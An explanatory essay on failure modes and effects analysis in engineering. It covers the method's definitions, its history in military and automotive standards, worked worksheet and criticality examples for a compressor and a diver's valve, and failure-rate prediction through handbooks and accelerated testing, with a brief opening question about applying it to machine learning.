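# Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in Ships, Aircraft, Spacecraft and Cars, and Whether It Transfers to Machine Learning

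## What FMEA is and where it came from

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding a product's weaknesses while it is still being designed. Engineers list every way each part or function can fail, trace how each failure would affect the whole product, and change the design where the effect is unacceptable. Makers of ships, aircraft, spacecraft and cars use FMEA, under rules that differ by industry.

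In an FMEA of a bicycle, the front brake cable could be one *item*. It can snap, rust solid inside its housing, or stretch until the lever touches the handlebar. These are separate *failure modes* because they have different consequences. The *failure cause* of a snap is often metal fatigue, in which the steel strands bend at the lever every time the rider brakes and break one after another. The *failure effect* spreads in three steps: the cable stops carrying any pull, the front brake stops gripping, and the bicycle takes much longer to stop. *Severity* is how bad that last step can get. The engineer rates the worst credible outcome, in which the rider rolls into a junction and is killed by a lorry, even though most snapped cables only frighten the rider. That rating justifies a design change, such as adding a second brake with its own cable or making the bend at the lever gentler so that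 the strands last longer.

The standard definitions of most of these terms come from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-1629A. *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), which the engineering society SAE wrote to update the military standard, repeats several of them almost word for word. SAE defines a failure as an item's inability to do its required job within limits specified beforehand. Every brake cable stretches a little, but it has failed only when it stretches past a limit that the designer set. The analysis therefore cannot begin without a specification of what the item should do.

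A failure mode is the observable way in which an item fails, not the cause of the failure. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a centre that collected reliability data for the Defense Department, gives the example of a transistor with a cracked chip. The crack is a physical flaw that causes the failure mode, an open circuit that a technician can measure from outside. Engineers separate the mode from its cause because the effects follow from the mode. A bicycle loses the same brake whether the cable frayed or corroded through. An engineer can therefore trace effects without knowing the physics of the failure, but needs the physics (or a long record of past failures) to know which modes exist, how often each will occur and how to prevent it.

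A *single point of failure* is an item whose failure alone brings down the system, with no backup or procedure to compensate. On a bicycle with one brake, the brake cable is a single point of failure. It no longer is if the bicycle has a second, independent brake that can stop it alone. When engineers also rank the failure modes by severity and probability together, the analysis is called a *failure modes, effects and criticality analysis* (FMECA). Car makers long ranked failure modes by a risk priority number, the product of three scores from 1 to 10. Many people, as well as SAE, use the term FMEA whether or not the analysis includes a ranking.

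FMEA is meant to change designs, but it had a poor reputation for doing so, even among its sponsors. The Department of Defense conceded in its foreword that the greatest criticism of FMECA was probably how little it had improved designs. It blamed analysts who worked too late and too far from the designers, and advised starting as soon as any preliminary design information existed, then adding detail as the design grew. *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses* (Dussault, 1983), a survey for the US Air Force, reported that people often saw the analysis as "a necessary evil" that was slow, expensive, and finished when the design was already hard to alter.

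### Kinds of FMEA

Engineers use a *design FMEA* to examine a product's design and a *process FMEA* to examine the steps in making the product. For example, even if a bicycle's design is faultless, a worker may leave the bolt that clamps the brake cable too loose, so that the cable slips out at the first hard stop. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, observes that the earliest FMEAs look more like design FMEAs, although process FMEAs seem to get the most emphasis today.

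Engineers carry out a design FMEA differently depending on how much of the design exists. Once they have drawings and a parts list, they can do a hardware FMEA, in which they imagine each part failing and trace the effect up through the assemblies to the whole system. The Reliability Analysis Center says this is usually the final FMEA for a design.

Earlier in the design, there may be only a diagram of what the product has to do. Engineers then do a *functional FMEA*, in which the entries are functions. The front brake's function is to turn hand force into braking force. It can fail by not braking, braking too weakly, braking when the rider has not touched the lever, or not releasing. An engineer can list these failures before anyone has chosen between a steel cable and a hydraulic hose.

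SAE adds an *interface FMEA*, which covers the connections between parts, such as signals, wires, hydraulic lines and cables. An analyst who followed SAE strictly might well put the brake cable in the interface FMEA. The boundaries between the kinds of FMEA are conventions, and the Reliability Analysis Center expected complex projects to mix the hardware and functional approaches as different subsystems reached different stages.

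### Forward from the part, backward from the accident

An engineer doing an FMEA reasons from the failure of one item to its consequences, whether the analysis starts with the smallest parts or with large assemblies. SAE and Dussault both call this reasoning inductive.

Fault tree analysis, the other classic technique, works backward from one accident, called the "top event". The analyst works out what could immediately cause it, joins those causes with "and" or "or", and repeats the process for each cause until no cause can be broken down further.

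Suppose that the top event T is "the rider cannot stop in time". The front brake fails if its cable snaps (A) or its pads wear out (B). The rear brake fails if its cable rusts solid (C) or its pads wear out (D). Rain on steel rims (W) weakens both brakes together. If a plus sign stands for "or" and multiplication for "and", then

T = W + (A + B)(C + D) = W + AC + AD + BC + BD.

Multiplying out the brackets gives every combination that leads to the accident in this small model: four pairs of failures, and rain by itself. An FMEA of the same bicycle would list A, B, C and D separately, each with the effect "one brake lost". Each would look tolerable, because the analyst assumes that everything else still works. The FMEA would miss the pairs, and it would also miss the rain, because rain is not the failure of a part. Dussault says that a fault tree covers combinations of failures and outside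 influences, while the ordinary FMEA table does not.

Engineers have names for both gaps. A rider who uses only the front brake will not notice that the rear cable has rusted solid, so C is a *latent failure*, one that stays hidden until a second failure exposes it. Rain can produce a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent items at once.

Fault trees also have a gap, since they start only from accidents that somebody thought to put at the top. On some older bicycles, a short cross-cable joins the two arms of the front brake above the tyre, and the main cable holds it up. If the main cable snaps, the cross-cable can drop onto the tyre, catch in the tread and lock the wheel, throwing the rider over the handlebars. A fault tree for "the rider cannot stop" will never include this accident, because the bicycle stops too suddenly. An analyst who starts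 with the snapped cable and asks what happens next has a fair chance of finding it. Engineers therefore often use both techniques, and the Reliability Analysis Center counts data for building fault trees among the products of a FMECA.

### The history in documents

Sources disagree about who invented FMEA. According to the most common account, including IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the US military developed the method in the 1940s and set it down in procedure MIL-P-1629 in 1949. The Reliability Analysis Center credited NASA instead in a guide to the military's own standard. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, dates the method's current form to the 1960s, when NASA engineers reworked it for the Apollo flights.

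Surviving documents suggest that FMEA began in the military, though the evidence is weaker than the common account implies. Dussault dates the standard worksheet formats to the 1950s, and NASA opened only in October 1958. NASA wrote its *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) for Apollo. NASA was therefore an early and important user of FMEA, but very probably not its inventor.

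The 1949 procedure is harder to trace. The 1980 standard has the same number, 1629, which suggests that it descends from the 1949 procedure, but the Department of Defense listed only two predecessors on the standard's cover, from 1974 and 1977. In its short history of the subject, SAE traces formal methods to the aerospace industry's needs in the early 1960s and does not mention 1949. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, Jimmy123 asked who had ever seen MIL-P-1629, and nobody who replied produced a copy. A forum thread is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 1949 date, which many people repeat and few can check.

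The history is clear from 1967, when SAE published ARP926, a "Fault/Failure Analysis Procedure" for aerospace and one of the first from any professional society. The US Navy followed in 1974 with MIL-STD-1629 (Ships), and an aeronautical standard, MIL-STD-2070, came out in 1977. In November 1980 the Department of Defense replaced both with MIL-STD-1629A, for use by all its departments and agencies. According to the Reliability Analysis Center, the vast majority of FMEAs and FMECAs followed the 1629 standard by 1993, in commercial industry as well as in the military. Outside the United States, the International Electrotechnical Commission issued its own general procedure, IEC 812, in 1985.

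Barsalou finds that Ford and Toyota were both using FMEA before 1977, although some authors credit Ford with creating it that year and others with bringing it to cars. The scandal over fuel-tank fires in Ford's Pinto, to which many accounts tie the company's interest in FMEA, broke in 1977 and so cannot explain any earlier use. Ford's clearest contribution is its 1988 manual, which applied FMEA to manufacturing processes as well as product design. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors then agreed on a joint manual, which the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) released in 1993. According to *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995), a revised version, the SAE recommended practice J1739, replaced it soon afterwards.

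Meanwhile the military cancelled its own standard. SAE traces this to a 1994 memorandum in which William Perry, then Secretary of Defense, told the Department to rely more on commercial products and practices; many other military standards were also cancelled. Richard Harpster, in a comment under Barsalou's article, dates the cancellation to August 1998 and says the reason was that the standard was ineffective. SAE's explanation is better supported, since its committee coordinated the replacement with the Department's reformers. Harpster adds that the cancelled standard still appears as a requirement in military quotations.

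Two documents now contain most of the general guidance. The International Electrotechnical Commission renumbered its procedure as IEC 60812 and last revised it in 2018. For cars, the AIAG and the German carmakers' association, the VDA, published a joint handbook in 2019. Barsalou regards the handbook as a combination of the American and German approaches, while Harpster considers it little more than a repackaging of the German one.

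### From steel cables to trained models

Almost all of this history concerns hardware. The Department of Defense excluded software from its 1980 standard. Three years later Dussault wrote that the conventional techniques had not suited systems combining hardware and software, because these have a vast number of possible configurations. Engineers still adapted the method to software. Dussault already described a software FMEA, in which the analyst starts from the functions a program must perform, and by 2001 SAE had included software in its recommended practice.

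A trained model is even less like a brake cable, because engineers do not write out its behaviour themselves. In machine learning, they choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm tunes those numbers on examples until the outputs are good enough. The part of a car's software that picks out pedestrians in a camera image is usually a trained model, and so is the language model behind a chatbot.

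The Reliability Analysis Center's list of what an analyst needs for a hardware FMEA starts with "complete theory or knowledge of the system". Nobody has that for a large trained model. A functional FMEA requires less, because the analyst doesn't need to know how each block works internally, but the analyst must still describe what the block does and how its output can go wrong. FMEA was developed for parts whose physics engineers understood, and the question is whether it also works for parts whose inner workings they do not understand.

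## How the worksheet is filled in

Engineers do much of the work of an FMEA before they fill in the first row of the worksheet, the table that records the analysis with one failure mode per row. The worksheet in MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's 1980 standard, has columns for an identification number, the item, its function, the failure mode and its causes, the mission phase, the effects at three levels, how the operator finds out about the failure, anything that compensates for it, its severity, and remarks.

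Engineers have kept using the standard since the military cancelled it. The Standards.ie catalogue entry *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980) appears to date the withdrawal to 4 August 1998, which agrees with Harpster's date. The Defense Standardization Council (2011) still listed the standard as "Canceled Without Replacement", but the Department of Defense tells companies that they may choose a cancelled document to meet its requirements. The Department of the Army's *Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (2006) still described the standard to Army engineers eight years after the withdrawal.

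### Defining the system

The Department of Defense used an air compressor to show how to draw a system. A motor powered by three-phase electricity at 440 volts turns the compressor at 3,510 revolutions a minute to deliver high-pressure air. Oil lubricates the moving parts. Sensors measure temperature and oil pressure, and an automatic shutdown can stop the machine. A relief valve lets air escape if the pressure gets too high.

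The Department published no completed worksheet for this machine, but the machine is simple enough to work through. Suppose the compressor sits in the engine room of a patrol boat and fills a tank with the air that the crew use to start the diesel engines.

The analyst begins with a written account of what the system has to do in each phase of each mission, for how long, and in what surroundings. The patrol boat has three phases that matter. At its mooring, the compressor fills the tank. In harbour, the crew stop and restart the engines often, which uses a lot of air. In the open sea, the engines run for hours and need no air from the tank. If the compressor's motor burns out in the open sea, the crew have hours to repair it, but in harbour the boat may run out of air with its engines stopped and drift into a pier.

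The analyst also writes down what counts as a failure, with a limit for every output. On the patrol boat, the compressor might have to fill an empty tank within 30 minutes, and the shutdown might have to stop the motor within five seconds of the oil pressure falling below 2 bar. The Department of Defense wanted contractors to make every effort to record these ground rules before the analysis began. They could add rules later if the requirements changed, but had to identify the additions separately.

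The analyst next draws two kinds of diagram. A *functional block diagram* shows the electric power, torque, oil, air and signals that pass between the blocks, and the analyst follows its arrows to trace where a failure spreads. A *reliability block diagram* shows which functions depend on which. The boat needs the power supply, the motor, the lubrication and the compressor to deliver air, so the analyst draws these four in a line to show that losing any one stops the delivery. The compressor can deliver air without the relief valve and the automatic shutdown, so those go in a separate diagram for protecting the machine and the crew. An analyst who drew only the diagram for delivering air could easily overlook them.

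The analyst must also decide how finely to divide the system. Engineers call each layer of detail an *indenture level*. The levels might run from the boat to the compressor, its lubrication system, the oil pump and the pump's shaft. The Department of Defense told contractors to go down to the lowest level at which an item could cause a catastrophic or critical failure. For less serious items, they could stop at the level where maintenance crews make repairs. For example, if crews always replace a broken pressure gauge whole, the worksheet doesn't need a row for the gauge's needle.

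Each extra level adds rows. An analyst who divides the compressor into 60 parts and finds three failure modes for each has 180 rows, or more if some modes have different effects in different phases.

The levels also connect the columns of the worksheet, because an effect at one level is a failure mode at the next level up. Suppose sludge blocks the narrow tube that carries oil to the pressure sensor and traps the old pressure inside. For an analyst studying the tube, the blockage is the failure mode, and the effect is that the sensor still reads the old pressure. For an analyst studying the sensor, the wrong reading is the failure mode and the blockage is its cause. For an analyst studying the whole shutdown system, the failure mode is that the motor keeps running when the oil runs low. Each analyst can therefore use the results from the level below instead of starting again.

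### Parts or functions

On the patrol boat, a functional FMEA could have a single entry for the automatic shutdown, "stop the motor when the oil pressure is low". The shutdown can fail to stop the motor, stop it too late, or stop it for no reason.

A hardware FMEA of the same shutdown has entries for the sensor, the wiring, the relay and the heavy switch that cuts power to the motor. The contacts of that switch can weld together, which keeps the motor running even though the sensor and relay have worked. The hardware analyst can also see from the drawings whether the oil-pressure display and the shutdown use the same sensor. If they do, one bad sensor both disables the shutdown and misleads the crew. A functional analyst cannot see this, because functional analysis treats "display the pressure" and "stop the motor" as separate functions.

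The Reliability Analysis Center says a functional FMEA needs a functional breakdown of the system, block diagrams, a theory of operation, ground rules and any software specifications. A hardware FMEA also needs schematics and a parts list. Analysts normally work through functions from the top down and parts from the bottom up, although the Department of Defense allowed either kind of analysis to start at any level and go in either direction.

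When a design is partly finished, an analyst can combine the two approaches. The Center advises analysing the outputs of assemblies that exist only as concepts, and analysing finished assemblies down to their components.

### The checklist of failure conditions

The Department of Defense gave analysts a checklist to stop them from listing only the failures that came to mind first. They had to check every output against six typical failure conditions and a seventh category for failures specific to the system. The relief valve on the compressor can fail in all six typical ways.

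| Condition on the checklist | What the relief valve does |
|---|---|
| Premature operation | Opens while the pressure is still normal |
| Failure to operate at the prescribed time | Stays shut when the pressure is too high |
| Intermittent operation | Flutters open and shut |
| Failure to cease operation at the prescribed time | Stays open after the pressure has returned to normal |
| Loss of output or failure during operation | Opens, then jams shut while the pressure is still too high |
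| Degraded output or capability | Opens only partway, so that air escapes too slowly |

The checklist helps the analyst look beyond the failure many people would think of first, a valve that stays shut. The valve could also open too early or fail to close, and either could leave the boat without air to start its engines. If the designer sets the valve to open at a higher pressure, it will open by accident less often, but the pipes will come closer to bursting before it opens.

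The checklist helps less with the seventh heading, "other unique failure conditions", because the analyst needs to know the machine to fill it in. For example, Ingersoll-Rand warns owners of its compressors to install a relief valve in the discharge pipe between the compressor and any possible restriction, such as a shutoff valve. If a fitter installs the relief valve beyond the shutoff valve and someone closes the shutoff valve, pressure builds up where the relief valve cannot release it. The relief valve has not failed in any of the ways covered by the other six headings. An analyst who knows about this danger can enter it as a failure of the connection between the parts, but no general list of conditions would have suggested it.

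The analyst also lists each probable independent cause of every failure mode. Corrosion, paint, ice or a spring of the wrong stiffness could each hold the relief valve shut, so a designer who deals only with corrosion has not removed the failure mode.

### Four rows for the compressor

The Department of Defense divided severity into four categories:

| Category | Worst potential consequence |
|---|---|
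| I: Catastrophic | Death, or loss of the whole weapon system, such as an aircraft or ship |
| II: Critical | Severe injury, major property damage, or major system damage that ends the mission |
| III: Marginal | Minor injury, minor property damage, or minor system damage that causes delay, unavailability or a degraded mission |
| IV: Minor | No injury or damage, but unscheduled maintenance or repair |

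If these descriptions did not fit an item, the contractor could write similar ones based on the loss of the system's inputs or outputs, and the customer had to approve them.

Once the categories are defined, an analyst could fill in four rows for the patrol boat at its mooring, with the compressor filling the tank before departure.

| Item and failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the compressor | Effect on the boat | How the crew find out | What compensates | Severity |
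|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor stops turning (burnt-out winding) | No torque | Delivers no air | Sails late | Air pressure stops rising | Air already in the tank | III |
| Oil pump delivers too little oil (worn gears) | Oil pressure falls | Stops before its bearings overheat | Sails late | Low reading, then shutdown | Automatic shutdown | III |
| Oil-pressure sensor always reports normal pressure (blocked tube) | False signal | No protection against low oil pressure | None alone; if the oil pump also fails, the compressor seizes and the boat cannot sail | No sign | Nothing proven | II (double failure) |
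| Relief valve stays shut (corrosion) | No air escapes | No protection against high air pressure | None alone; if the outlet is also blocked, a pipe bursts and kills a sailor | No sign | Nothing | I (double failure) |

The motor's row applies only at the mooring. The same burnt-out winding needs a separate row for the harbour, rated Category II if the boat could drift into a pier and suffer major damage.

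To fill in the oil pump's row, the analyst has to know what the oil does. Suppose the machine is a screw compressor, which squeezes air between two meshing rotors. According to *TM 5-4310-452-14*, a technical manual for one model, the oil cools the air, seals the gaps around the rotors, and lubricates the rotors, gears and bearings. A loss of oil can therefore first appear as hot air or weak pressure, which the crew could mistake for signs of a different fault.

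The Department of Defense pointed out that an operator at first knows only the symptoms, and that a more likely fault might produce the same ones. The analyst therefore has to record how the operator can tell the faults apart. For example, a low oil-pressure reading could come from a worn pump or a faulty sensor, and the crew could find out which by connecting a separate gauge.

The analyst also considers what happens if the operator does the wrong thing. After an automatic shutdown, a sailor in a hurry might decide it was a false alarm and restart the compressor without oil. If the analyst lists "crew restart after shutdown" as compensating for false alarms, the worksheet should also include the damage a restart can do when the alarm is real.

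### One failure at a time

The oil pump's row lists a mild effect because the analyst assumes that the sensor works. The Department of Defense told analysts to trace the effects of each failure as if it were the only one in the system. With a working sensor, a worn pump leads to a shutdown and a late departure. A stuck sensor likewise does no harm while the pump is working, but the two failures together destroy the compressor.

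Analysts accept this limitation because the number of combinations grows quickly. With n failure modes there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a compressor with 180 failure modes has 180 × 179 / 2 = 16,110 pairs. Filling in a row by hand for each pair would be impractical, and most rows would describe two unrelated failures.

The Department made an exception for failures that the operator cannot detect. If the oil pump wears out, the crew see the shutdown and repair the pump, so the boat seldom sails with a worn pump for long. The crew would not notice a stuck sensor, so it could go unrepaired for years, until the oil pressure falls. For a latent failure like this, the analyst must assume that it has already happened, add a second failure, and check whether the two together could be catastrophic or critical.

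If ten of the 180 failure modes are latent, 10 × 170 + 45 = 1,745 pairs include at least one latent mode, about a ninth of all pairs. The analyst can dismiss many of the 1,745 quickly because the two failures cannot affect each other.

When adding the second failure, the analyst also asks whether the crew would then notice anything. The Department distinguished normal, abnormal and incorrect indications. An incorrect indication is a false reading from a faulty instrument. If the display and the shutdown share the stuck sensor, the crew see a normal oil pressure reading while the bearings run dry. The compressor's temperature sensor may still stop the machine, but the analyst can count on it only if someone has shown that the temperature rises soon enough to save the bearings. Until then, the analyst leaves "nothing proven" in the "what compensates" column.

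Safety devices get similar treatment. A relief valve operates only when the pressure is too high, so its failure would seem harmless to an analyst who assumed that everything else was working. The Department therefore told analysts to assume the condition that makes the device necessary, which for a relief valve is a blocked outlet and rising pressure. The analyst must mark the result as a double failure so that readers do not think the pipe will burst as soon as the valve corrodes.

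The convention works best when crews notice ordinary failures and repair them before another occurs. It works less well on a long voyage without spare parts, where a visible failure can go unrepaired for weeks and a second can follow. The Department also told analysts to identify "passive and multiple failures" with catastrophic or critical results, which goes well beyond one latent failure combined with one other. Analysts need a fault tree to search for such combinations systematically.

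### From a row to a design change

The Department of Defense gave first priority to eliminating Category I and II failure modes, so the relief valve and the sensor come before the motor. If the analyst has failure rates, a criticality analysis can also help set the order.

A simple check before each start can catch the stuck sensor. When the compressor has been idle, the true oil pressure should be close to zero, so the designer can make the controls block the start if the sensor already reads normal. The sensor can still stick, but the crew will find out at the next start.

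The relief valve is harder to check, because it may go for years without opening. The designer could choose a valve with a lever that lets the crew open it by hand, and schedule a monthly test. This test would show that the valve can move, but not that it will open at the right pressure, so the crew would still need to remove the valve occasionally and test it on a bench. A second relief valve would also help, provided the same corrosion did not seize both.

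Design changes can introduce new failure modes. If the oil pressure falls slowly after the compressor stops, the new check could wrongly report a working sensor as stuck and prevent the compressor from restarting when the crew need air. The Department therefore required analysts to repeat the FMEA for every part of the system that the designers changed.

It also required the contractor to carry out each recommendation or record why not. If a Category I or II failure mode remained, the contractor had to justify keeping it. NASA's spacecraft programmes later relied heavily on this requirement.

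The analyst needs information and help from other people to fill in the worksheet. Designers supply drawings and studies comparing alternative designs. Test engineers supply reliability data, ideally from the same equipment under the same conditions of use. When no such data exist, the analyst has to use data from handbooks or similar equipment. Maintenance staff know which failures a crew can find and repair at sea.

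The Reliability Analysis Center allows a design engineer, a reliability engineer, an independent evaluator or any combination of them to do the analysis, as long as they thoroughly understand how the system works and what it is for. The designer of the shutdown knows it best but may share the mistaken assumption that made it unsafe. An outsider may question that assumption but misread the drawings.

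The Center expected analysts to present their results at four formal reviews: the preliminary and critical design reviews, a review before production, and an inspection of the first finished article. For each review, the Department of Defense wanted an interim report that compared alternative designs and highlighted the worst failure modes, the possible single points of failure and the proposed corrections. The final report also had to list every item the analysts had left out and explain why.

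### Late analyses and what they cost

Contractors could do all of this and still change nothing if they did it too late. The Department of Defense warned the officials who wrote the contracts that an analysis had "made no contribution", however thorough, if it gave no usable information by the time of a decision. A rough analysis in time was more useful than a detailed one that arrived when changes had become costly or impossible.

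If the analyst proposes the check on the patrol boat's oil-pressure sensor before anyone designs the controls, it might add one line to a specification. Once the controls are in production, the same change could require new circuits, tests and manuals for every boat. A manager might then reasonably accept the risk, even though the analyst was right about it.

The problem is hard to avoid because the best information, the drawings and the parts list, arrives after the designers have made most of their choices. Analysts who follow the Department's advice to start early and add detail later can catch a missing shutdown while it is cheap to add, and leave welded contacts and blocked tubes until there are drawings to study. But this means paying for the same analysis several times, which a contractor has little reason to do if it expects the customer to judge only the final report.

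Published figures for the cost of an FMECA are rare. Hall, Milliren and Schneider (1983), in *Missile and Space Systems Reliability vs Cost Trade-Off Study*, gathered costs from 13 missile and space programmes for the US Air Force. On the major programmes in full-scale development, the stage at which engineers complete the detailed design, reliability work averaged 326 person-months a year, and FMECA took about 10% of the reliability budget. At the study's figure of about 153 working hours a month, FMECA took roughly 5,000 hours a year on each programme.

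Despite the large number of worksheets, FMECA took only about 0.4% of the engineering budget at that stage, as reliability work as a whole took about 4%. The true share was probably higher, because Hall and colleagues counted the help that other engineers gave to FMECA and other reliability tasks under a separate heading. They also warned readers not to use these raw averages to estimate costs. Even so, the figures suggest that the analysis was cheap compared with the design work it was supposed to improve.

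In the same figures, reliability work in the earlier validation phase averaged only 46 person-months a year, and FMECA took 4% of that, or less than two person-months. The yearly FMECA effort was about 18 times as great in full-scale development. Some of that increase is natural, because a detailed design has far more parts to analyse. The averages for the two phases also come from different sets of programmes. But two person-months a year is very little for the phase in which a large missile or spacecraft programme could still have changed its design cheaply.

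## Failure rates and the physics behind them

An analyst who has filled in the worksheet knows how bad each failure mode could be, but not how often to expect it. A criticality analysis, the step that turns an FMEA into an FMECA, adds that estimate. The Department of Defense gave a formula for it in 1980:

C = β × α × λ × t

The *criticality number*, C, is the number of times engineers should expect one failure mode to cause the stated loss during one phase of a mission. The part's *failure rate*, λ, multiplied by its operating time, t, gives the expected number of failures of any kind. The share of those failures that occur in this mode is α, so a part's α values add up to one if the analyst has listed every mode. Finally, β is the chance that the mode, once it has occurred, leads to the loss that determined its severity category.

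Suppose the patrol boat also carries a diver, who gets air from the boat through a valve and spends ten hours under water on each mission. The valve fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 500,000 hours, so λ × t = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | α | β | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck closed | Diver loses air and may drown | I | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Leaking | Air runs short and the dive ends early | III | 0.5 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
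| Stuck open | Air runs to waste and the dive ends early | III | 0.2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The diver carries a small reserve bottle. The analyst judges that it would save the diver half the time if the valve stuck closed, so β for that mode is 0.5. The other two modes always end the dive early, so their β is 1.

The Department told analysts to add up an item's criticality numbers only within one severity category. The valve has two totals, 3 × 10⁻⁶ in Category I and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ in Category III. Combining them into a single total of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ would give a diver's drowning the same weight as a shortened dive. A designer could then reduce the total more by halving the leaks, which removes 5 × 10⁻⁶, than by ensuring the valve never sticks closed, which removes only 3 × 10⁻⁶. Comparing single modes across categories is misleading for the same reason, since the leak's criticality number is more than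 three times that of sticking closed, which can kill the diver.

Analysts compare failure modes by plotting them on a *criticality matrix*, with severity on one axis and either the criticality number or a probability level on the other. The modes nearest the corner where both are high need attention first.

The formula is less exact than it looks. The Department described β as the analyst's judgement and suggested a value between 0.1 and 1 for a "probable" loss. Two competent analysts could both call the diver's death probable, but if one entered 0.2 and the other 0.9, their criticality numbers would differ by a factor of 4.5. Without data on failure modes, α is a judgement too. The Department therefore told analysts to use the numbers only as indicators of relative priority.

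Analysts who had no failure rates could instead sort failure modes into five levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". The Department defined each level as a share of the overall probability of failure, with more than 20% counting as frequent and less than 0.1% as extremely unlikely. If "overall" means the part's own failures, a leak in the diver's valve is frequent because leaks account for half of the valve's failures, even though the valve fails only once in 500,000 hours. Levels defined this way can rank the failure modes of one part, but they could badly mislead someone comparing a reliable part with an unreliable one.

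### Where the rates come from

For electronic parts, the Department of Defense's main source of failure rates was its own handbook, MIL-HDBK-217. An engineer looks up a base rate for the type of part and multiplies it by factors for the conditions of use. In the Department's worked example, a part has a base rate of 0.1 failures per million hours, and factors of 1.5 for the application, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for quality raise it to 7.2. A later edition, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), lists 14 environments, from laboratories to guided shells in the barrel of a cannon. To get the rate for a circuit board, the engineer adds the rates of its parts to a rate for the board itself.

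Almost all the models in that edition assume a constant failure rate, meaning that a ten-year-old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The chance of a failure within t hours is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. For the diver's valve, both come to about 0.00002. The assumption makes the arithmetic easy, but *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) argues that it is wrong for real electronics. Parts with manufacturing defects tend to fail early, so the rate falls at first, then rises as the surviving parts wear out.

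The handbook covers electronic equipment, so the analyst would need another source for a mechanical valve. Field records of similar valves in similar service would be best, because they include the effects of salt, vibration and clumsy repairs that laboratory tests leave out. But field records take time to accumulate. Peter and colleagues note that commercial products such as phones typically stay on the market for only two to five years, which leaves little time to collect failures and build a model from them. Data are so scarce that the statisticians who derive handbook rates use incomplete records instead of discarding them, and treat "missing" as a category of its own.

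### Ageing a chip in an oven

Engineers can also make parts age faster. According to NASA guidelines, semiconductor makers do this because their products fail so rarely. If a type of chip fails ten times per billion hours of operation, a laboratory running 1,000 of them would wait an average of 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, for one failure.

Many of the processes that wear out a chip are chemical or physical reactions that go faster when the chip is hot. For example, the thin insulating layer inside a transistor slowly breaks down under voltage. Atoms have to get over an energy barrier for such a process to advance, and heat gives more of them enough energy to do so. Engineers call the height of the barrier the *activation energy*, Eₐ, and measure it in electronvolts (eV). The Arrhenius relation gives the speed of the process at absolute temperature T:

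rate = A × e^(−Eₐ/kT)

Here A is a constant for the process and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in normal use removes A and leaves the *acceleration factor*:

AF = e^[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a test at 125 °C (398 K) and normal use at 55 °C (328 K), Eₐ/k is about 8,121 and 1/328 − 1/398 is about 0.000536, so the exponent is about 4.354. The acceleration factor is e^4.354, or about 78. Testing for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 125 °C is therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours (almost nine years) of use at 55 °C.

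Chip makers use this calculation routinely. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses the same temperatures and activation energy, and the company lists a factor of 77. According to Texas Instruments, the default test under the standards of JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, is 1,000 hours at 125 °C, but most modern chips are tested for 300 hours at 150 °C instead. Analog Devices lists a factor of 258 for the hotter test, so at 0.7 eV the two are almost equivalent: 1,000 × 77 and 300 × 258 both come to about 77,000 hours.

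To turn the test into a failure rate, Analog Devices divides a number from a statistical table, χ², by 2 × N × H × AF, where N is the number of chips, H is the hours each one spends in the oven, and AF is the acceleration factor. The value of χ² depends on how many chips fail and how confident the engineer wants to be. If 1,000 chips survive 1,000 hours without a failure, χ² is 1.83 at 60% confidence, and the estimated upper limit is about 12 failures per billion hours. Without the acceleration factor, the limit would be about 900.

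Most of that improvement comes from an assumption about physics. Engineers must know which mechanism will wear out the chip, because each mechanism has its own activation energy. Many of these energies are between about 0.6 and 1 eV, according to Electronics Cooling (2017), a trade magazine. Across that range, the same 1,000 hours in the oven could represent anything from 42,000 hours to about 500,000. When engineers assume the activation energy instead of measuring it, the assumed value alone determines the acceleration factor, according to a reference manual from the software company ReliaSoft.

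The same mechanism must also limit the chip's life at both temperatures, an assumption that the standards organisation ASTM calls crucial to the final estimate. If the oven melts a plastic that would never soften in normal use, the engineer learns nothing about how the chip would fare over nine years at 55 °C. It is more dangerous for the test to miss a failure that would happen in normal use. Solder joints, for example, often crack because a product repeatedly heats up and cools down, and a long test at one steady temperature can miss this. Heat does not age the program stored on a chip, so engineers cannot use an oven to shorten software testing.

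### Predicted and observed reliability

Engineers can fairly claim to understand the physics of a failure when they know its mechanism and control the temperature, but that claim is much weaker for the failure rates many of them enter in their worksheets.

In the early 1960s, reliability engineers split into two groups. One fitted curves to failure records, which led to the handbook. The other studied how parts physically break down, an approach now called *physics of failure*, and held its first symposium in 1962. Peter and colleagues recount that the handbook's keepers rejected the second group's models as too complex. Some later models for microchips required details of the manufacturing process that companies preferred to keep secret. The handbook adjusts for temperature, but it lumps together mechanisms that respond to heat differently. Its failure rates therefore mostly summarize how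 older parts failed, with limited physics behind them.

The handbook's predictions can be badly wrong for new technology. When engineers extended its model of a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip, the model predicted an average of 13 seconds between failures.

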